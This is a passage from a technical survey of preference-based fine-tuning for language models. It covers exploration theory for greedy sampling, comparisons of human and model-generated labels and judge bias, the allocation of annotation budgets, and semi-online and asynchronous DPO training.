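| PILAF | −9.80 | −12.30 | −4.88 | −6.42 |

(Feng and colleagues print −8.96 for the online objective of the XPO variant, but their own reward and KL figures give −8.07.)

In the iterative setting, PILAF reached the other methods' final rewards with about 40% less training. It used 60% of the labels but 1.5 times as much generation per label, so total generation fell by only 10% and the saving was mainly in labels. In the online setting, plain sampling reached nearly the same reward as PILAF, but the trained policy moved further from the reference policy.

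PILAF makes better use of comparisons but hardly broadens the range of answers sampled. If training has not yet changed the probability of a rare good answer, that answer's implicit reward is zero, which gives the altered policies no basis for sampling it more often.

### The case for greedy sampling

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* that a learner does not need an exploration bonus. In each round, their algorithm compares a response from the current policy with one from the reference policy, fits a reward model to all the labels so far, and adopts the policy that would be optimal if this reward model were correct. The algorithm is called greedy because it uses its reward estimate without adjusting for uncertainty, though the policy it adopts is still random.

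With rewards between 0 and 1, the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ in the formula for the best policy lies between 1 and $e^{1/\beta}$, and so does its average $Z(x)$. Every policy that could be optimal for some reward function therefore satisfies

$$e^{-1/\beta} \le \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le e^{1/\beta}$$

The learner always keeps some probability on every response that the reference policy can generate, and the optimum depends only on those responses.

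The rest of the proof has three steps:

1. The shortfall is at most $1/\beta$ times the average squared error of the estimated reward. The error enters squared because the objective is flat at its maximum, so a small change in the policy costs very little.
2. The average in this bound runs over responses from an unknown policy. Because of the bounded ratio, it is at most a fixed multiple of the average over responses that the learner actually samples.
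3. Squared errors on sampled responses shrink roughly like $1/t$, and the sum of $1/t$ over $T$ rounds grows like $\log T$.

For example, suppose two responses are equally good and the reference policy writes them equally often. At $\beta = 0.1$, the learner loses 0.011 points if its estimate of the gap is off by 0.1, but only 0.003 if it is off by 0.05. Without the penalty, the learner would always choose the response with the higher estimate, and a wrong choice would lose the full difference in reward. In worst-case problems, the amount lost shrinks only like $1/\sqrt{t}$, which gives the usual regret of $\sqrt{T}$.

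The final bound is of the order of

$$e^{1/\beta}\, d \,\log(NT/\delta)$$

where $N$ is the number of candidate reward functions, $\delta$ the allowed chance of failure, and $d$ the eluder dimension. The eluder dimension measures how often a new comparison can still surprise a learner that fits all the earlier ones.

### The size of the constant

At $\beta = 0.1$, the ratio bound is $e^{10}$, about 22,000, and the same factor multiplies the regret bound. A learner that never leaves the reference policy loses at most 1 point per round. Even with $d = 1$ and all other constants removed, the greedy bound improves on this only after about 276,000 rounds, more than the 200,000 labels in Asghari and colleagues' largest experiment.

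Wu and colleagues also give an offline version with explicit constants. Its guarantee of coming within 0.1 of the optimum with 95% confidence requires about 3 trillion comparisons at $\beta = 0.1$, even with perfect coverage and only two candidate reward functions. Real training needs far fewer, so the theorem shows how the error shrinks as comparisons are added but doesn't explain why so few are enough in practice.

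The bounded ratio also limits how much a rare response can matter. A response with a reference probability of one in a billion has a probability of at most 22 in a million at the optimum, so missing it is not a large loss by the theorem's measure. The table shows what happens at $\beta = 0.1$ if a learner never finds the one answer that is better than all others, depending on how much better it is.

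| Reference probability | Better by 1: probability at the optimum | Loss in $J$ | Better by 3: probability at the optimum | Loss in $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 69% | 0.12 | over 99.99% | 2.08 |
| 1 in a million | 2.2% | 0.002 | over 99.99% | 1.62 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.002% | 0.000002 | 99.99% | 0.93 |

A reward range of 1 is a strong restriction, because it means the best answer beats the worst only 73% of the time. If annotators prefer the rare answer 95% of the time, the reward gap is 3 and the ratio bound rises to $e^{30}$, or about 10 trillion. The best policy then gives the one-in-a-billion answer most of the time, and a policy that misses it does much worse.

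So the two theories are consistent. Wu and colleagues' regret bound includes a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$, and they ask whether it is necessary. Xie and colleagues' example suggests that some exponential factor is necessary, since a response from the reference policy is no more likely to contain the rare answer.

*When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) proves that greedy sampling explores enough by itself if the penalty is sufficiently strong, with regret that grows only polylogarithmically and does not depend explicitly on the eluder dimension. As the penalty weakens and the policy concentrates on fewer responses, added exploration gives the better guarantee.

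However, a strong penalty only lowers the target, and the rare answer can still be useful to users. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (2026) converts Wu and colleagues' bound into one on regret without the penalty, for a class of general preference models. The conversion must account for the best policy's penalty, which is $\beta$ times its KL divergence from the reference policy. Keeping this penalty small requires a small $\beta$, which makes $e^{1/\beta}$ large again.

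Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, measures only whether the learned reward ranks the best response first, not whether the policy has all the right probabilities. On this measure, the total regret of greedy online learning stays bounded however long training runs. Offline, the number of comparisons needed for an error of $\varepsilon$ grows only like $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. These bounds are plausible because a learner can identify the best response long before it knows every reward precisely.

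The result requires the best response to beat every other possible response by a fixed margin, for every reward function under consideration. Language rarely meets this condition, since a good answer usually has equally good paraphrases. The bound can also be billions of rounds if the best response is extremely rare and the learner cannot infer its reward from similar ones, because the learner then has to wait until that response appears. Kang supports the theory with a controlled simulation.

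### Preferences that go round in circles

Annotators may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, for example because each pair draws attention to a different quality. No set of rewards can represent such a cycle. A general preference model instead assigns a probability directly to every pair. The training target then becomes a Nash equilibrium, which here means a policy that no other policy beats on average once KL penalties are applied to both.

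Wu and colleagues prove logarithmic regret for greedy sampling in this setting too, whereas earlier work had implied $\sqrt{T}$ regret. Their bound again includes $e^{1/\beta}$. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that INPO, a standard method, can actually need a number of samples that grows exponentially with $1/\beta$. INPO trains the policy in rounds on comparisons between the policy's own responses, so a rare response can stay undiscovered even if it would beat most of what the policy writes.

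Their theoretical method, ENPO, trains a second policy to find opponents that the collected comparisons provide little information about. It also adds a term that keeps the main policy close to its own recent responses. These changes remove the exponential factor, but the method needs on the order of $t^3$ labels in round $t$, or about a million in round 100. A variant called BENPO achieves logarithmic regret without the exponential factor if the learner can solve the preference game exactly in each round. Neither is practical for a language model, so Nan and colleagues built a less demanding approximation, DENPO.

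### Results with language models

The direct evidence for greedy sampling in these papers comes from small simulations. Wu and colleagues used six possible responses and $\beta = 1$, which gives a ratio bound of only 2.7. Greedy sampling learned at about the same rate as optimistic methods, with slightly higher regret. Exploration hardly matters at that setting, so the problem Xie and colleagues describe could not show up in the test.

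Exploration bonuses have had modest results on real models. Xie and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on three batches of 20,000 prompts. Compared with the same procedure without the bonus, XPO raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 27.3% to 29.4%, and the score on Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, from 24.9 to 27.2. They caution that results can differ by 3 to 4 points between random seeds, so neither gain is clear. XPO also came close to a model trained on the best and worst of eight responses per prompt, while generating a quarter as many responses. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, the XPO variant earned less reward than plain sampling in both settings.

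Nan and colleagues compared three methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with three runs each and the same 20,000 prompts in each of three rounds. The table gives average win rates and standard deviations.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.6% | 36.4% |
| XPO | 40.8% ± 0.6 | 45.3% ± 2.6 |
| INPO, default step size | 45.8% ± 0.5 | 50.8% ± 1.9 |
| DENPO, default step size | 44.3% ± 0.8 | 50.7% ± 2.1 |
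| INPO, steps eight times as large | 26.8% ± 1.6 | 17.7% ± 5.4 |
| DENPO, steps eight times as large | 47.9% ± 1.5 | 55.1% ± 2.2 |

At the default step size, exploration did not improve results. DENPO did better than INPO at large step sizes, which made INPO worse than the starting model. This looks more like improved stability than the discovery of rare answers. DENPO's extra term raises the probability of responses the policy has recently generated, the opposite of what XPO's bonus does. In this respect, the term resembles the small constant that kept Asghari and colleagues' policy from collapsing.

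With the default setting of $\beta = 0.0025$, INPO gained 17 points on AlpacaEval 2 in three rounds, even though under the worst-case theorem, failure could last for something like $10^{43}$ samples at that setting. On ordinary chat prompts, the starting model evidently writes good answers often enough for plain sampling to find them.

A developer can also find rare answers by sampling from other models, as Melikidze and colleagues did with thirty models. A stronger model may routinely write an answer that a weaker one writes once in a million attempts. This does not help when no available model writes the answer, for instance a new kind of proof that annotators could recognise but not produce. Xie and colleagues proposed XPO with such cases in mind, but they did not test them in their chat and benchmark experiments.

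## Labels from models in place of labels from people

Every response pair needs a label. *Balancing the Budget* cites a team that paid $0.67 per human comparison, while a GPT-4o comparison cost $0.0011, about 600 times less. At these prices, a model can make far more mistakes than a person and still be the better value, as long as its mistakes are unrelated to one another. If the mistakes share a cause, such as a bias toward long answers, the trained policy learns the same bias, and buying more labels doesn't remove it.

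### A strong model as judge

The simplest procedure uses no human labels. The developer gives a strong model the task, a list of criteria and both responses, and asks for a short rationale and a choice. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o label Anthropic's dialogues and a set of Reddit summaries this way. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on the labels with DPO, then used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to compare its responses with those of the same model before DPO, on 4,000 test prompts per dataset.

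| Labels used for training | Win rate, dialogues | Win rate, summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| Original human labels | 51.0% | 59.4% |
| Human labels corrected by a reward model | 55.7% | 60.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus 6–7% corrected human labels at random | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, plus 6–7% corrected human labels on doubtful pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |

Training on GPT-4o's labels worked nearly as well as training on the original human ones, although neither set improved the model much on dialogues. To make the corrected labels, the team trained a reward model on all the human labels and reversed those that didn't match its predictions, which were 25% of the dialogue labels and 20% of the summary labels. They treated the corrected labels as the true human preferences in all their other experiments.

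### A small annotator trained on human labels

A developer with some human labels can train a small model to imitate them. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, presented at ICLR in 2026, Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) trained reward models of 125 and 500 million parameters on 30% of a dataset's human labels. These annotators then labelled the remaining 70% for a larger policy. Each pair's DPO loss is multiplied by the annotator's confidence,

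$$C = 2\,\sigma(s_w - s_l) - 1$$

where $s_w$ and $s_l$ are its scores for the preferred and the rejected response. A difference of 0 gives a weight of 0, a difference of 1 gives 0.46, and a difference of 3 gives 0.91.

The table compares this method with ordinary DPO on all the human labels. Each figure is the share of prompts on which an existing reward model scored the trained policy's response higher than the response from the model before preference training.

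| Data | 1.3B policy: all human labels | 1.3B policy: 30%, weighted | 7B policy: all human labels | 7B policy: 30%, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 69.2% | 72.9% | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| Helpfulness | 70.2% | 72.7% | 58.5% | 70.8% |
| Both together | 71.9% | 69.9% | 72.7% | 75.2% |
| Reddit summaries | 54.2% | 59.5% | 63.4% | 64.4% |

The weighted method won seven of the eight comparisons. In a separate test, using 20% of the human labels gave 70.3%, compared with 69.7% using all of them. The 20% subset is still 34,000 labels, or about $23,000 at $0.67 each.

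The annotators matched only 63–69% of the human labels, which makes the result surprising. But the reported agreement between people on these dialogues is also only about 63%. A model fitted to tens of thousands of noisy labels averages out much of the noise, and the weights reduce the influence of near-ties.

The experiment doesn't separate these two effects, because Afzali and colleagues weighted only the model's labels. Each result also comes from a single run. The policies had different starting models, fine-tuned on responses that either people or the small annotator had preferred, and a weaker starting model is easier to beat. When both methods trained on the same 70% of the pairs, the lead over human labels shrank with policy size, from 9.9 points at 1.5 billion parameters to 1.8 points at 14 billion.

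In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) use at most 500 human labels. They run each response through a language model, record the activations of its middle layers, and fit a linear classifier, or probe, that separates preferred from rejected responses. The probe then labels up to 50,000 pairs for preference training. Its accuracy was 57–62% on Anthropic's dialogues and about 75% on Nectar, a general chat dataset. Policies trained on the probe's labels did better than policies trained directly on the same 500 human labels.

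The 50,000 labels contain no more information about the annotators than the 500 labels the probe learned from. They probably help because they also reflect what the language model already represents about good answers.

### The policy's own implicit reward

A policy trained with DPO can label its own responses. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) do this with DICE, the method in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*. In each round, the policy writes 16 responses to a prompt, and the system scores each one by its implicit reward minus a penalty, $\alpha\,|y|$, proportional to its length $|y|$. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses become the preferred and rejected responses in a new pair. They choose $\alpha$ so that preferred and rejected responses have about the same average length. Half the training data comes from these pairs and half from the original preference data.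 The trained policy then becomes the next round's reference policy.

This needs no new labels, but the initial DPO training does need labels. Here they came from UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labeled, so neither stage used human comparisons. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for the better of each method's two rounds.

| Further training | 7B Zephyr | 8B Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
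| None | 12.7% | 18.2% |
| More DPO on the original data | 13.4% | 22.5% |
| Labels from the same model, prompted as a judge | 15.4% | 21.8% |
| Labels from the implicit reward (DICE) | 20.7% | 27.6% |

On 500 pairs of the policy's own responses, the implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o 69.8% of the time, compared with 62.4% for a separate reward model trained on the same data. This suggests that the implicit reward works well for comparing responses like the policy's own. The gains may be somewhat overstated, because Chen and colleagues tuned the KL penalty on AlpacaEval 2, though they did so for every method.

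### The same error rate, with and without a shared bias

Suppose a developer has $670 to spend on labels. The developer can buy either 1,000 human labels at $0.67 each, of which 10% are wrong, or about 609,000 model labels at $0.0011 each, of which 25% are wrong.

If the errors are random, a label with error rate $\varepsilon$ is worth about $(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ correct labels. Suppose an error-free annotator would pick the first response with probability $\tfrac12 + \delta$. Random errors change this to $\tfrac12 + (1-2\varepsilon)\delta$. The signal shrinks by the factor $1-2\varepsilon$, while the noise in each label stays about the same for a close pair, so training takes $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many labels. The same factor appears in a theorem in *CoAct* about mixing correct and noisy labels.

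By this rule, the human labels are worth 640 correct labels and the model labels about 152,000. The human labels would be the better purchase only if the model were wrong more than 48.4% of the time. At the generation cost assumed earlier, the extra responses would raise the price of a model label by perhaps an eighth, which hardly changes the result.

Now suppose that a quarter of the pairs contain a short, correct answer and a long, padded one, and that users prefer the short one. The model labels every other pair correctly but always chooses the padded answer, so its error rate is still 25%. About 250 of the 1,000 human labels concern such pairs, and around 225 of these favour the short answer, whereas all 152,000 of the model's labels on such pairs favour the long one. Ten times the budget would buy 1.5 million labels with the same mistake, and a vote among several models would not correct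 it if they all chose the padded answers.

Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, give a model of this problem. People choose according to $\sigma(X^\top\theta)$, where $X$ is the difference in features between the responses, and the judge according to

$$\sigma(X^\top\theta + W^\top a)$$

where $W$ describes the features that bias the judge and $a$ is the strength of the bias. If length is the only feature in both, the judge's labels depend on length times $(\theta + a)$. They reveal the sum but not how much of it is human preference, so only human labels can separate the two.

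Even if the judge is calibrated beforehand, its labels may be biased on the pairs that are later selected. Suppose it overrates long answers by 10 percentage points on coding questions and underrates them by 10 points in casual chat. The errors cancel if the two are equally common. But if the selection rule takes 80% of its pairs from coding and the rest from casual chat, the judge overrates long answers by 6 points on average.

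Du and colleagues therefore select pairs by how much information they provide about human preferences when the judge's bias must also be estimated, giving more weight to errors that would change the policy. In tests with 17 model judges on human votes from the website Chatbot Arena, this method reduced the average shortfall of a proxy policy by 29.1% compared with a rule that ignored the bias when selecting pairs but corrected for it afterwards. The method needs earlier human labels to identify which features bias the judge, so it can miss a bias that those labels do not reveal.

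There is some evidence that alignment itself creates shared biases. Galatolo and Beloucif examined PRISM, a preference dataset from people of many backgrounds. In a pretrained model, preferred and rejected responses had clearly different average activations. After standard alignment, this difference shrank greatly or disappeared on PRISM but grew on mainstream datasets. The study measured internal representations, not how accurately the models judge responses, but it suggests that several aligned models could misjudge the same groups of users.

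### Sending doubtful cases to people

A developer can let a model label most pairs and pay people only for those it probably got wrong. *RLTHF* finds them in repeated rounds:

1. GPT-4o labels all the pairs, and a reward model trains on its labels.
2. The system ranks the pairs by how strongly the reward model agrees with GPT-4o's label.
3. It reverses the labels with the strongest disagreement and sends the next group of pairs to people.
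4. A new reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated several times, and on the pairs with strong agreement.

The team ran this on a quarter of each dataset and used the final reward model to relabel the rest. Human labels on 6% of the dialogues raised the reward model's accuracy from 74.7% to 89.6%, and human labels on 7% of the summary data raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. At $0.67 per label, the roughly 9,700 dialogue labels cost about $6,500, compared with $108,000 for labelling all the dialogues. The roughly 6,500 summary labels cost about $4,400, compared with $62,000 for the full set. The same number of human labels on random pairs raised accuracy far less. The resulting policies also beat those trained on all the corrected human labels, as the earlier table shows.

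Targeting works better here than in the experiments of Oh and colleagues, perhaps because the task is easier. GPT-4o is right on about three quarters of the pairs, so most human labels on randomly chosen pairs only confirm its label. The savings may still be overestimated. The labels treated as human came partly from a reward model trained on all the human labels, which probably made them easier for another reward model to learn.

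This kind of routing is also poorly suited to catching biases that the labeling model and the reward model share. If GPT-4o always preferred padded responses, the reward model would learn to prefer them too, so the two would agree and the padded pairs would not go to people. *RLTHF* checks some pairs with strong agreement, but the check covers less than 0.1% of the data.

*CoAct* looks for confident mistakes as well. The policy answers each problem eight times, and the most common answer becomes the preferred response and the rarest becomes the rejected one. An outside annotator labels pairs where the eight answers show little agreement, and pairs where agreement is high but the problem is unlike any the policy has been shown to solve. In the fourth round, 83–87% of the selected high-agreement pairs were wrong. Each round used 300 outside labels, but these came from GPT-5 with access to the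 correct answers, so the results do not show how many human labels the method would need.

### Whether self-labelling amplifies errors

A common objection to self-labelling is that a model trained on its own judgements becomes more confident in its mistakes. The DPO update shows how this can happen. Let $d$ be the implicit reward of the response the policy scores higher minus that of the other response. If the policy chose between them at random, picking the higher-scored one with its own predicted probability $\sigma(d)$, the average push towards that response would be $\sigma(d) - \sigma(d) = 0$, and the policy would learn nothing. If it always chooses the higher-scored response, the push is $1 - \sigma(d)$, which is positive whether or not the choice is right. For example, a policy that favours the worse response by 0.2 gets a push of 0.45 towards it.

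Self-labelling can therefore help only if the correct labels teach the model something that carries over to other pairs, and if they outweigh the wrong ones. The evidence on this is mixed:

- **Length.** Without a length penalty, the responses DICE preferred were on average 1,031 characters longer than those it rejected. When it trained on its own pairs alone, adding the penalty raised the win rate after one round from 13.3% to 18.9%.
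- **Weak judges.** Galatolo and Beloucif asked models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to judge Anthropic's dialogues. All were right between 47% and 51% of the time, no better than guessing, although the largest reached 89.9% on Nectar.
- **Hard problems.** In *CoAct*, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model began with 4.6% accuracy on competition mathematics. After one round it reached 8.5% with self-labels, compared with 11.4% for random selection without them. By the fourth round, the order had reversed, at 14.5% and 12.1%.
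- **No outside labels.** When the *RLTHF* team removed the human labels, reward model accuracy stayed between 73.5% and 75.7% over five rounds on both datasets. The errors did not visibly grow, but the model did not correct them either.

The usual remedy is to keep some outside labels in the training data. Chen and colleagues got their best results on Zephyr when half the data came from the original preference set, but even then saw no steady improvement beyond three rounds. In *CoAct*, adding self-labels to the outside ones raised accuracy on school mathematics from 36.4% to 41.2%, but on competition problems only from 11.95% to 12.12%. Self-labels seem to be a useful supplement where the policy is usually right, but to add little on the problems where it most needs improvement.

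### Splitting a fixed budget

In the example with the padded answers, the $670 is best split between human and model labels. One hundred human labels on the padded pairs cost $67 and would measure people's preference there to within about 3 percentage points. The other $603 buys 548,000 model labels for the remaining pairs. Just 20 human labels on padded pairs, costing $13.40, would reveal the bias, since people would contradict the model on about 18 of them, but it is hard to know which kinds of pair to check.

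*Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) derives a more general rule, though for comparing finished models rather than training them. A model judge can supply initial estimates of the preferences, and the rule then sets the probability that a person labels each comparison. The probability is lower for comparisons that cost more to label, and the rule scales all the probabilities to fit the budget.

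Developers also have to divide the budget between comparisons and demonstrations, which are example answers for the model to imitate. *Balancing the Budget* covers over 1,000 training runs that began with pretrained models. With fewer than 1,000 examples, using only demonstrations worked best. With more, the best mix was often about three quarters comparisons. On three of four tasks, 5,000 examples, a quarter of them demonstrations, worked as well as 20,000 examples, three quarters of them demonstrations.

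Using no demonstrations worked badly, especially in mathematics, where the pretrained model often gave an answer without any steps. Spending less than 10% of the budget on demonstrations taught it the format and improved results on such tasks by 15–20%. When people write the demonstrations for 50 cents to a dollar each, $670 buys roughly 1,000 examples of either kind, so a developer starting from a pretrained model with that budget should probably spend most of it on demonstrations.

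In *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026) found that the exact split matters less. With budgets of 5,000 to 15,000 examples, splits covering 55–75% of the possible range came within 10% of the best result on most tasks. If the best split gives 70% accuracy, for example, one that gives 63% is within 10%. The finding is compatible with the fourfold saving above, because closing a small gap in performance can take a lot of data. In their mathematics tests, the range of good splits generally widened as demonstrations became up to ten times as expensive as comparisons.

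They suggest testing five splits on the smallest model of a family, then splitting the larger model's data at the midpoint of the range that worked well. With a tolerance of 5%, this chose an acceptable split in 94.3% of cases. But the five splits run from all demonstrations to all comparisons, so a developer who tests them at the full budget has to buy a full set of each, which costs twice that budget. The procedure makes sense mainly when suitable data already exist or model labels are cheap enough to buy both sets.

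## How often responses must be sampled afresh

Fully online training draws new responses before every update, so each update has to wait until all of them have been generated and labelled. Developers can reduce this waiting by training on responses that are a few updates old, or by generating fewer responses and using each one more than once. With DPO, using slightly old responses reduces quality little or not at all. Whether developers can also generate fewer responses without losing quality depends on why fresh ones help.

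### Refreshing every few updates

Lanchantin and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO and varied $s$, the number of updates between refreshes of the model copy that generates the responses. For chat, they used 1,000 prompts from real ChatGPT conversations and made 1,500 updates with 32 prompts each. For comparison, they also trained the model fully online with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that compares each response's reward with the average for its prompt. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and scores on Arena-Hard, with an older GPT-4 and GPT-4o as judges.

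| Training | AlpacaEval 2: GPT-4 / GPT-4o | Arena-Hard: GPT-4 / GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.3 / 32.0 | 21.3 / 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 / 39.4 | 38.3 / 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 10$ | 81.6 / 61.1 | 59.4 / 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 5$ | 78.7 / 58.5 | 60.7 / 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 83.1 / 62.8 | 60.1 / 50.4 |
| Online GRPO | 75.2 / 59.1 | 55.0 / 54.3 |

(The paper's main chat table seems to have two columns under each other's headings. A second table confirms that GPT-4o's AlpacaEval figure for online DPO is 62.8, and that 60.1 belongs to Arena-Hard.)

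On AlpacaEval, refreshing every ten updates ($s = 10$) kept 93–95% of the advantage of online over offline training. Results on Arena-Hard are less consistent. There, $s = 10$ scores almost the same as online training with GPT-4 as judge, but 7 points lower with GPT-4o. Since $s = 5$ does better than $s = 10$ on one benchmark and worse on the other, much of the difference is probably chance variation between training runs.

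For mathematics, the team used about 260,000 problems with checkable answers and paired a random correct solution with a random wrong one. The figures are percentages of correct answers on three tests.

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 100$ | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 10$ | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 |
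| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 |
| Online GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 |

Here even $s = 100$ did as well as online training, but on chat it was too unstable to use. One likely reason is that 1,000 chat prompts last only 32 updates, so the policy would go through them all three times between refreshes. In mathematics, 100 updates use 6,400 different problems. The chat runs also had a KL penalty ten times weaker, and the experiments don't separate these explanations.

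The chat results give a cleaner comparison of offline and online training than the mathematics results, because every chat run kept the reference policy fixed. In mathematics, the semi-online and online runs also replaced the reference policy at each refresh, while the offline run kept the original.

### Waiting time and responses

Semi-online training reduces waiting time but not the number of responses that must be sampled. The chat runs used 48,000 prompts (32 at each of 1,500 updates), and the policy had to answer each of them whether $s$ was 1 or 10. Waiting time falls because, with $s = 10$, the system copies the weights 150 times instead of 1,500 and can generate and score responses to 320 prompts in parallel between copies.

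Sampling fresh responses less often would matter most with human annotators. Refreshing every ten updates would turn the 313 successive batches of labels in Google DeepMind's online run into 32 larger ones, so one slow annotator would hold up training far less often. Nobody has shown that this works with human annotators; Lanchantin and colleagues used a reward model instead.

To use fewer responses, the policy has to learn more from each one. *Asynchronous RLHF* (Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared making one, two or three updates on every batch. With extra updates, models of 410 million and 1 billion parameters reached a higher win rate for the same number of generated responses, but the trade-off between win rate and distance from the starting model was worse.

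### Training while generating

An asynchronous system generates new responses on some processors while other processors train the policy on earlier responses. The policy keeps changing while responses are being written and while they wait in a queue, so the data become stale even if the system never uses a response twice, as *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) points out. *DORA* (2026) describes the usual safeguard, which is to train version $v$ of the policy only on responses from version $v - K$ or later, where $K$ is the limit on staleness.

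Noukhovitch and colleagues measured how stale samples can be before training suffers. A policy with 410 million parameters generated $N$ batches of Reddit summaries and was then trained on them one at a time, so the last batch was $N-1$ updates old when it was used. Every run made 256 updates on about 130,000 samples.

PPO, the classic reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, did about equally well at $N = 1$ and $N = 2$ but got worse as $N$ grew further. All its runs lay on the same curve of win rate against distance from the starting model. Stale responses slowed the policy's progress along this curve but did not lower its win rate at a given distance, so longer training might recover some of the lost win rate.

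Online DPO tolerated stale responses best and was the only method to learn a reasonable amount at $N = 64$, when the policy generated new responses only four times in the run. Fine-tuning on the better of two responses tolerated staleness much less, which suggests that DPO benefits from contrasting the two. Larger policies also tolerated staleness better, but a larger reward model made no difference.

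Asynchronous training on responses only one update old matched the final quality of synchronous training and ran about 25% faster for a 2.8-billion-parameter model and 40% faster for an 8-billion-parameter chatbot. Part of this speed-up comes from faster text-generation software rather than from generating and training at the same time. In the summarisation tests, the synchronous system generated text with a training library, which the team measured to be 12 times slower than the specialised library used by the asynchronous system.

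Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony*, go further and train models on a store of past responses, favouring recent ones and those with high rewards. They report at least fourfold speed-ups and better results than online DPO. Their method improves as the generators add more responses to the store, so it too mainly saves time.

### Why long responses age badly

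Most recent work on asynchronous training concerns reasoning models trained with GRPO and similar methods. These methods tolerate old responses less well than DPO does, because they estimate how an update would change the current policy's average reward using responses from an older policy. The standard correction multiplies each response's contribution by an importance weight, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)$. If the current policy is twice as likely to write a response as the old one was, the response counts double.

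For a whole response, this weight is a product over tokens, so small changes accumulate. Suppose training has shifted each token's log-probability by an independent random amount with a standard deviation of 0.05. The log of the weight then has a variance of $0.0025$ times the number of tokens, and a batch of $n$ responses is worth about $n\,e^{-\text{variance}}$ fresh ones. A batch of 512 responses with 200 tokens each is worth about 310 fresh responses. With 2,000 tokens each, it is worth only three or four, because a few responses with huge weights dominate the update.

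Long responses also take the longest to generate, so they tend to be the stalest. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) includes this link between length and staleness in its tests. Weighting tokens separately or capping the weights reduces the variance but introduces bias.

Better corrections can keep training stable on older responses. *Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the learning rate when a batch is worth few fresh responses. It reports stable training on responses up to 128 updates old and, on a task with long sequences of tool calls, the same performance as synchronous training in 40% of the time. In *GAC* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model averaged 53.7% on seven reasoning benchmarks when trained on responses 16 updates old, compared with 53.8% for synchronous training. Without the correction, GRPO collapsed at 32 updates.

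DPO needs no importance weights because its loss is valid for pairs from any source. Sampling responses from an older version of the model changes which pairs DPO trains on, but not the loss on a given pair. Chat answers are also shorter than reasoning traces, so preference fine-tuning should be among the easier cases for asynchronous training.

### A puzzle about resampling

Fresh responses clearly help when they come with new labels. The reward model that Lanchantin and colleagues used had learned from other preference data, so each pair it scored gave the policy new information. But online training also does better than offline training when the developer has only one fixed set of comparisons, fits a reward model to it, and uses that model to score new responses. This is odd because, as Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) explain in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, the policy's samples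 contain no new information about what people prefer, and fitting a reward model can only lose information from the original labels.

They also prove that, under ideal conditions, fitting a reward model and then optimizing a policy against it gives the same policy as DPO. Both methods fit a reward by maximizing the probability of the recorded choices. If explicit and implicit rewards can represent the same functions, both methods find the same reward, and DPO's policy is already the best one for it.

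The proof assumes exact optimisation and, when there is a reference policy, that the network can represent the best policy. Under these assumptions, the result holds for any number of comparisons, whichever responses they cover. If online training still performs better in practice, one of the assumptions must fail in a way that favours it.

### Coverage and the policy's own mistakes

A common explanation is that stored comparisons leave out many of the responses the policy produces. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) work out the effect of one DPO update in a simplified setting where each response has its own parameter. The log-probability of a response changes in proportion to both how often the response appears in the data and how far its true chance of winning exceeds the chance predicted by the implicit reward,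 so a response that never appears gets no correction.

Suppose a policy gives a confident falsehood in 5% of its answers to some question, and no stored pair contains it. Offline DPO then has no training pair that directly lowers the falsehood's probability. An online system will sample it in about one of every twenty responses to that question and can make it less likely. This is what people usually mean when they say that online training lets a policy correct its own mistakes. In the classic argument for interactive learning, the learner instead makes a mistake and practises recovering from it, but Swamy and colleagues note that a language model normally can't delete what it has written.

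Coverage can also improve from round to round, because a better policy generates more of the responses that matter. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves that a well-designed source of responses, computed once before training, can guarantee near-optimal coverage in all later rounds. An earlier algorithm needed more rounds as the number of features grew. But online methods still learn only from responses the policy generates, a limit that the survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) also stresses.

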